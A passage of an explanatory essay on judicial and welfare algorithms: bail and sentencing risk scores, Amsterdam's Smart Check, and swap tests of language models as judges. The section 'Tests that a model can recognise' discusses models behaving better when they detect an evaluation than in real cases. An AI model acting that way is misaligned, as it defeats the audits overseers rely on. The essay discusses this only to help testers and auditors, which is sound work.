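| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| White defendants spared money bail | 450 | 150 | 43% |
| Black defendants spared money bail | 50 | 150 | 33% |

Neither judge treats black and white defendants differently, but the state now has a ten-point racial gap where it had none. An auditor who checked only the score, or each judge separately, would miss it. No black defendant is worse off than before, so the complaint is that the same score now brings a better chance in one courtroom than in the other.

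Some of Kentucky's gap may have a less innocent cause. The Intercept (2020) reports a finding that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, and that more than half of the law's initial effect had disappeared by 2016. The abstract of the 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer mentions race, which is a reason to be slightly cautious about the racial difference.

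The reform reduced the jail population less than the figures on money bail suggest. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The two sets of figures are compatible because many defendants who face money bail pay it and are released.

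### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for felony sentencing and told them the scores should help lower the prison population. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, according to the abstract of a talk by the law professor Megan Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). But Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

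Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to score high, but courts have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges remained lenient to young defendants whatever their scores. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. The largest change would have been relatively more prison for defendants under 23.

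This counts against treating every departure from a score as an error. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old man is applying a standard that the score leaves out, and she applies it to every 19-year-old. This point also weakens the New York simulation, because some of the "mistakes" a model could correct may be choices of this kind.

The results on race are mixed. The 2019 version found no evidence that the scores had widened racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that seemed to use them most, black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants'. Such an effect may not show up in a statewide average if many judges ignore the score. Stevenson's talk reported racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

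### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

Researchers can avoid some of these puzzles by deciding at random which cases come with a score. Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. The PSA doesn't use race or sex. In some cases the judge received the scores with an overall recommendation, and in the others the judge had only the usual material, including a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job and family.

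The PSA had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, and it seemed to make little difference to racial gaps. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky. If that pattern is real, the judge's use of the score widened the gap between the sexes, even though the score used no data on sex.

The analysis covers only one judge, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), although the wider experiment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A judge who sees scores in some cases may also start to apply similar reasoning in cases without them, which would hide part of the scores' effect. Randomisation shows the average effect of the scores, but not which defendants were released because of them, since nobody can tell whether a judge who agrees with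 a recommendation would have made the same decision without it.

In a trial of the PSA in Utah, judges made the first decision from paper files alone, so researchers could see almost everything the judges saw, as *Triage Score* (2026) explains. This removes a source of doubt present in Dane County, where the judge might have reacted to something at the hearing that the data don't record, such as a defendant's manner. The Utah researchers also randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice was always judged with the score or always without it.

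The judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County all used simple points systems before 2020, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about how officials would use a more accurate or more persuasive tool.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few officials have tried as hard to build a fair system as those in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It had good reason to be careful. Dutch authorities using a risk-profiling algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam gave Smart Check's code, documents and test results to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To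 Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that people can inspect. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

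No one lost a benefit because of a flag alone. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness and chose an unusual one. The table gives figures for the city's original model, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An application counts as positive if investigators judged it worth investigating.

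| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The city aimed to equalise the last row because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected equal PPVs because it thought they concerned the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups.

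But the city's measure divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, when only those who did nothing wrong can have a grievance. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had unsound applications. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share in the last row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. The model would have passed the city's test but failed the one ProPublica applied to COMPAS. Even these base rates are doubtful, because the city admitted that its staff's labels involved subjective judgement.

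### Reweighting the model

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

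The developers tried to correct only the bias by nationality. They changed how much each past case counted in training:

| Past case | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | More weight | Less weight |
| Not worth investigating | Less weight | More weight |

The retraining data in effect contained fewer problem cases among non-Western applicants, so the model learned to put less weight on facts that were more common among them. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out cases.

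Lighthouse Reports found that other disparities grew. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed more in the share of their flags that were mistaken, and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison. The theorems rule out perfect equality on several measures at once, but they don't turn every gain on one measure into a loss on another, so the journalists go too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. For instance, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would also narrow the gap in the table's first row.

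Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised a better objection, that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that this would be hard to notice. Emily's score, which looked right when checked by race but wrong when checked by sex, had the same problem. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the whole project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, and went ahead.

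### The live pilot

In spring 2023 Amsterdam began using the model on real applications, and the model had processed nearly 1,600 by the end of the summer. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations when the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications with real problems. The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their code and data. Still, they depended on the city to run the tests, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce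 some of its earlier results.

The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to, because with so few cases a model could be biased and the analysis still be inconclusive. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of them. The significance test used for disparate impact gives this gap a z-score of about 1.8, slightly too low to rule out chance.

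The surplus of flags more likely came from the training data. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such cases will tend to overestimate how many people should be investigated. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that wouldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

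Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

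### Back to the caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its own staff, which organisations rarely do, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model later wrongly flagged in the pilot. So when Amsterdam scrapped the model, it returned to a process that was biased against the same groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the choice "a bit like no decision".

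It is hard to say whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current human figures to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. Either way, the published figures concern wrongful flags, so they don't show whether the people who finally granted or refused benefits treated the groups alike.

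Stopping was still defensible, because a city that can't tell whether a new system is better has little reason to test it on welfare applicants. But this doesn't show that the caseworkers are any better than the model. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

In October 2026 journalists reported that the fraud unit of UWV, the Dutch national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board has had an internal analysis of the fines since December. If the analysis compares only the fines, it has the same weakness as raw release rates, because it doesn't show whether the two groups broke the rules equally often. The social affairs minister has asked for an investigation.

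De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Another Dutch agency, which pays childcare benefits, has used a model since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large sums. It offers them a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. As in Mayson's example, a false positive should lead only to an offer that someone doesn't need. But the Netherlands Court of Audit found in May 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent who accepts the help may therefore be giving evidence to a fraud investigator. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency was still using the model in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

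## Language models tested as judges

Researchers can't test language models as judges the way they test risk scores, because no later event shows whether a ruling was right. Instead, they give a model a case file, change one fact that the law treats as irrelevant, such as the defendant's sex, and see whether the ruling changes. They can run the same file through a model a thousand times, which they can't do with a human judge.

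### Changing one fact at a time

The method comes from the résumé experiments on hiring. The tester changes only details in a defendant's file, so no one has to estimate, as counterfactual fairness requires, what her life would have been like if she had been a man.

Suppose a model sentences 100 thieves, first with files that describe them as men and then with files that describe them as women. Eighty sentences stay the same, ten get a month longer and ten get a month shorter. The average sentence is the same for both sexes, but changing the defendant's sex changes the sentence in one case out of five. Testers therefore need to measure both how often rulings change and whether the changes tend to favour one group.

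They also need to rerun the files unchanged. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different rulings, even with the temperature setting at zero, which removes most of the randomness. If 15% of sentences change on a plain rerun and 18% change when the defendant's sex is changed, sex probably accounts for only about three of the 18 points. The rest is inconsistency, the same fault as that of Gert's umpire, who kept changing the strike zone.

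A model can pass such tests and still judge badly. A model that gives every thief the maximum sentence will pass, and one that relies on a proxy, such as a long criminal record, can pass if the tester doesn't vary that proxy. The tester also has to know which facts are irrelevant, and that depends on the charge. A defendant's job shouldn't affect a sentence for theft, but it may matter in a bribery case.

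### *LLMs on Trial*

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran tests of this kind on 16 language models, using real criminal cases from China. They took 1,100 judgments from a collection that legal experts had annotated, and listed 65 traits that shouldn't affect a sentence. Twenty-five concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's wealth or the victim's religion. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The traits have 161 possible values in total, and applying each value to each judgment gives 177,100 versions of the cases.

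For each trait, the researchers wrote short sentences that differ only in the trait's value, such as "Defendant is male" and "Defendant is female", and put one in the file. They left out crimes for which the law makes the trait relevant. The model saw each version separately, so it couldn't compare them. They told it to ignore its identity as an AI, act as a judge proficient in Chinese law, and return the crime, verdict, type of punishment and number of months, with no explanation.

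This set-up differs from a real court in two ways that may matter. When an inserted sentence contradicted the rest of the file, the researchers told the model to give priority to the inserted sentence, which draws attention to the trait. The model also could not write reasons. If Justice Sheehan was right that people who try to justify a first impression often find it is wrong, the same may be true of some models.

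The first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the trait does, averaged over all the traits:

inconsistency = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of cases that change with the first trait, and w₁ is the number of usable cases for that trait. For example, if 20% of 1,000 cases change with the defendant's sex and 5% of 500 cases change with the time of the crime, the inconsistency is 15%. The paper's text gives an average of about 18%, but the results for the 15 models tested at a temperature of zero average 21%. They range from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. At a temperature of one, the results range from 28% to 84%. The measure doesn't subtract the changes that rerunning an unchanged case would produce, so it overstates how often the traits made a difference.

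The second measure, bias, is better at separating the effect of a trait from noise. For each trait, Hu and colleagues estimated whether a change of value tended to lengthen or shorten the sentence:

ln(sentence + 1) = level for the case + effect of the trait + error

The sentence is measured in months. The level is the same for every version of a case, so differences in the seriousness of the crimes can't distort the comparison. Because the equation uses logarithms, an effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. The table converts some results for two Chinese models into percentages.

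| Change in the file | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −2.8% | +5.7% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | +1.7% | −8.7% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7.3% | +6.4% |
| Judge is homosexual, not heterosexual | −8.1% | −6.1% |
| A higher court hears the case, not a primary court | +7.1% | +2.7% |

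Both models gave thieves longer prison sentences when the judge had no savings, although a judge's savings have no bearing on how long a thief should spend in prison. The two models showed opposite biases regarding women and ethnic minorities, so language models do not all share a single bias. Still, where the defendant's sex mattered, most models were more lenient towards women, and many of the biases resembled those that earlier studies had found in human courts. The effects are mostly modest, since a 5% difference in a five-year sentence is three months.

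Researchers tested 96 values for each model at a significance threshold of 10%, so chance alone should produce about ten apparent effects per model. The 15 models had between 12 and 39, with a median of 26, and for 14 of them the number was too high to attribute to chance. That calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, which they aren't, because they reuse the same cases. But 26 is so far above ten that this dependence is unlikely to explain the result.

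The third measure, unequal inaccuracy, checks whether the models' sentences differ more from those human judges imposed for some groups than for others. Suppose the judges gave men and women 150 months each, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both sexes, because it is off by 50 months for each. Thirteen of the 15 models were clearly more accurate for some groups than for others, and a fourteenth was borderline. Unequal inaccuracy is the weakest of the three measures because it treats the human sentences as correct. If judges were too harsh on people from the countryside, a model that copied them would count as accurate.

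The size of the errors is more worrying than their distribution. The models missed the actual sentence by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the sentence. Since a sentence can't be more than 100% too short, the models must often have been far too harsh. Courts shouldn't let such models sentence anyone, even if they were equally harsh to everybody.

Models with more inconsistent rulings showed fewer biases, which is unsurprising because inconsistency makes biases harder to detect. Models whose sentences were closer to those of human judges showed more biases, which suggests that models pick up judges' biases along with their sentencing habits. Training a model to imitate a country's courts more closely may therefore make it less impartial.

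Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. But the newest model tested was released in January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized models that answer without working through the problem first. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models courts could use in late 2026.

### Which side comes first

In a dispute between two parties, testers can also swap the order in which the model reads their arguments. Suppose a model rules on 1,000 disputes between landlords and tenants, once with the landlord's papers first and once with the tenant's:

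| Result of the two rulings | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The landlord wins both times | 400 |
| The tenant wins both times | 350 |
| Whoever comes first wins both times | 200 |
| Whoever comes second wins both times | 50 |

The order of the papers decides a quarter of the disputes. Landlords and tenants gain equally from coming first, so the flaw looks neutral between them. But courts usually put the claimant's papers before the defendant's, which gives an advantage to whichever side sues more often. If landlords bring all the cases, they will win 600 of the 1,000, whereas they would win 450 if the tenants' papers came first. The order effect is also a failure to hear both sides properly, because the same argument gets less weight when it comes second.

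Order effects were large in early models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked models which of two answers to a question was better, then asked again with the answers swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. The researchers had chosen very similar answers, so these figures apply to close cases. Order should matter less in clear cases, though these seldom go to trial.

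Order effects are easier to correct than most biases. A court can run every case in both orders and send those with conflicting results to a human. In the example, that would be 250 disputes. The remaining 750 rulings would no longer depend on the order, though they could still be wrong.

### Names and dialects

Researchers have used name swaps most in studies of hiring. In older experiments with human employers, applicants with stereotypically black names got fewer callbacks. Recent language models have tended to favour women and black applicants instead.

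*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models by giving each a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asking which candidate was more suitable. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs could not favour either gender. Across 70 professions, all 22 models favoured women, choosing them about 57% of the time overall. Men were therefore selected about three quarters as often as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Most models also preferred the candidate listed first.

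The preference for women almost disappeared when the models rated each CV separately. A comparison forces the model to choose between two nearly equal candidates, so even a slight preference can decide the result. An employer could therefore reduce the bias by scoring applicants one at a time. By the same reasoning, this kind of bias is probably less of a risk for a benefits office, which decides each claim separately, than for a court that must choose between two parties.

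*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the bias also depends on how realistic the task is. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed it. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, the bias returned, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. It always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. The models could infer race from clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign that race had played a part.

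The two researchers had more success by changing the models themselves. They identified the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and sex, and neutralised them while it read an application. This usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1%, and always below 2.5%. This form of blindness also covers some proxies, because the model can't act on a neutralised inference about a person's race. But it doesn't help an applicant whose qualifications are worse because of past discrimination.

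In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked for a hypothetical verdict on the speaker. The models convicted speakers of African American English 69% of the time and the others 62% of the time. When choosing between life in prison and death, they chose death for 28% of speakers of African American English and 23% of the others. The models had no evidence about any crime, so a competent judge would have refused to rule. The study shows what associations the models of that period had learned, but not how they would have decided a case with a full file. Tests that change only the name at the top of a witness statement can miss this bias because they leave the dialect unchanged.

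Anyone who can use a system can run a swap test on it without seeing its code or records. That is a practical advantage over the evidence in the Workday case, where the plaintiffs couldn't get the company's own bias tests. But the test has to use the same product and instructions as the employer or court, because changes in wording can change the results.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would in real cases. Swap tests are fairly easy to recognise. Hardly any real file states that the judge is heterosexual, and two almost identical CVs under a man's and a woman's name look like an experiment on discrimination. Developers may also have trained the model on earlier swap tests. Karvonen and Marks's results are consistent with models behaving better in obvious tests, but they don't prove it, because the extra details might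 have changed the rulings for other reasons.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real files, showing only one version at a time and changing details that such files normally contain. They can also avoid well-known material. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, rewrote the short cases used in earlier studies so that models couldn't rely on having seen them in training. Liu varied how virtuous the victim seemed, and the prestige of a person's job, employer and qualifications, while keeping the rest of the case the same. None of these precautions guarantees that a model will behave the same way when the case is real. The only way to be sure is to repeat the swaps on a system in use, with copies of actual files, and not act on the results.

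### Precedent and sympathy

The tests so far assume that everyone agrees on which facts are irrelevant. Agreement is harder to reach when the fact is how sympathetic a party seems. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment was a simulated war crimes appeal with four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

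The judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o was influenced by precedent and not by sympathy, as were students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like the judges by changing its instructions, but this failed. They concluded that GPT-4o was a "formalist judge", one who decides only by applying legal rules.

The experiment is small. Its 31 judges were split among four versions of the same criminal case, so only about eight read each version. GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, because the case came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the model may have been trained on text about it (Posner and Saran, 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*).

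A follow-up tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger hurt in a road accident after accepting a lift from a friend. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule gives a definite test, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard, such as applying the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute, leaves more to judgement. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, unlike the judges. That score is impressive for the rule but harder to interpret for the standard, because two competent judges could reasonably disagree about how to apply it.

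These results can be read as praise or criticism of the model. *The Washington Post* suggested that they show the judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

Under the definition of impartiality used so far, whether a judge may be swayed by sympathy depends on whether the legal standard makes sympathy relevant. It usually doesn't when the question is whether a conviction was lawful. Two defendants who did the same thing are equally guilty, even if one is more likeable. A judge who acquits only the likeable one may feel merciful but is being partial, because the other defendant had the same claim to mercy. GPT-4o did better than the judges on this point.

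This doesn't establish that GPT-4o was the better judge, for two reasons. First, the law sometimes requires judges to consider things that also arouse sympathy, such as remorse, illness or a defendant's children at sentencing. A model that ignored these would be failing to apply the law. The experiment asked about guilt, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could take them into account. Second, precedents can be unjust, and sympathy for one defendant may first alert a judge that a rule treats a whole class of people badly. She isn't being partial if she then changes the rule for all of them. A model that always follows precedent would never make that change. To distinguish this kind of judge from one who has favourites, researchers would need to give each judge several defendants with the same legal claim but different personal appeal, which neither experiment did.

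Posner doesn't think AI will replace human judges soon. In a lecture in April 2026, he argued that human judgement still matters even as models improve, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Some lawyers hope instead that models will make human judges more objective by providing evidence of how ordinary people understand the words of a law. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen call this a false promise. They have good reason for doubt, because the judge still has to choose the model and word the question, and a judge who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until she gets it.

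### Courts that use AI

Abu Dhabi has gone further than most places in bringing AI into criminal cases. In July 2026, its Judicial Department announced a platform to support judges' decisions "under full human supervision and validation". The first phase was planned for September and the rest over 18 months. The department promises greater accuracy and consistency, but the official text, published by Aletihad, gives no test results for either.

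The first phase of Abu Dhabi's judicial AI platform began operating in late September. It includes a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts, which analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, citing laws and earlier rulings. According to Aletihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026), the recommendations don't bind the judge or affect her independence, and she makes the final decision.

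That safeguard deals with who is responsible for the ruling, but it may not remove a bias in the recommendation. Judges in Kentucky were free to ignore the state's bail recommendations, but many still changed their decisions because of them. A judge who receives a finished draft has even more reason to agree with it, since disagreeing means writing the judgment herself. A useful test would therefore cover both the judge and the assistant. Researchers could give judges drafts the assistant produced from altered files and see whether their final rulings differed.

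The department also has systems that need less supervision. Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) describes software that lifts restrictions on debtors once they have paid. Payment is a matter of record, so there is little room for partiality if the record is correct.

China has used AI in courts on a much larger scale. A system that Shenzhen's courts introduced in June 2024 has assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Officially, only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. Even a small bias would affect many people. If the system altered the result in 1% of these cases because of an irrelevant fact, more than 6,000 cases would be affected.

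Other countries have kept AI further from the decision. India is testing a tool for legal research and has another that takes dictation from judges (IANS, *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*, 2026). In England, the government plans to test AI that analyses case material, does legal research and identifies Crown Court cases ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*). These tasks can still influence a ruling. A summary that leaves out one side's best evidence could do as much harm as a biased recommendation, and the judge would be less likely to notice.

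Parties to private arbitration can decide for themselves how much to trust a machine, as they do when they opt in to the American Arbitration Association's system. Criminal defendants have no such choice, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of impartiality in criminal courts. The guidelines of Quebec's courts would bar a judge from using Abu Dhabi's assistant even if she checked every line.
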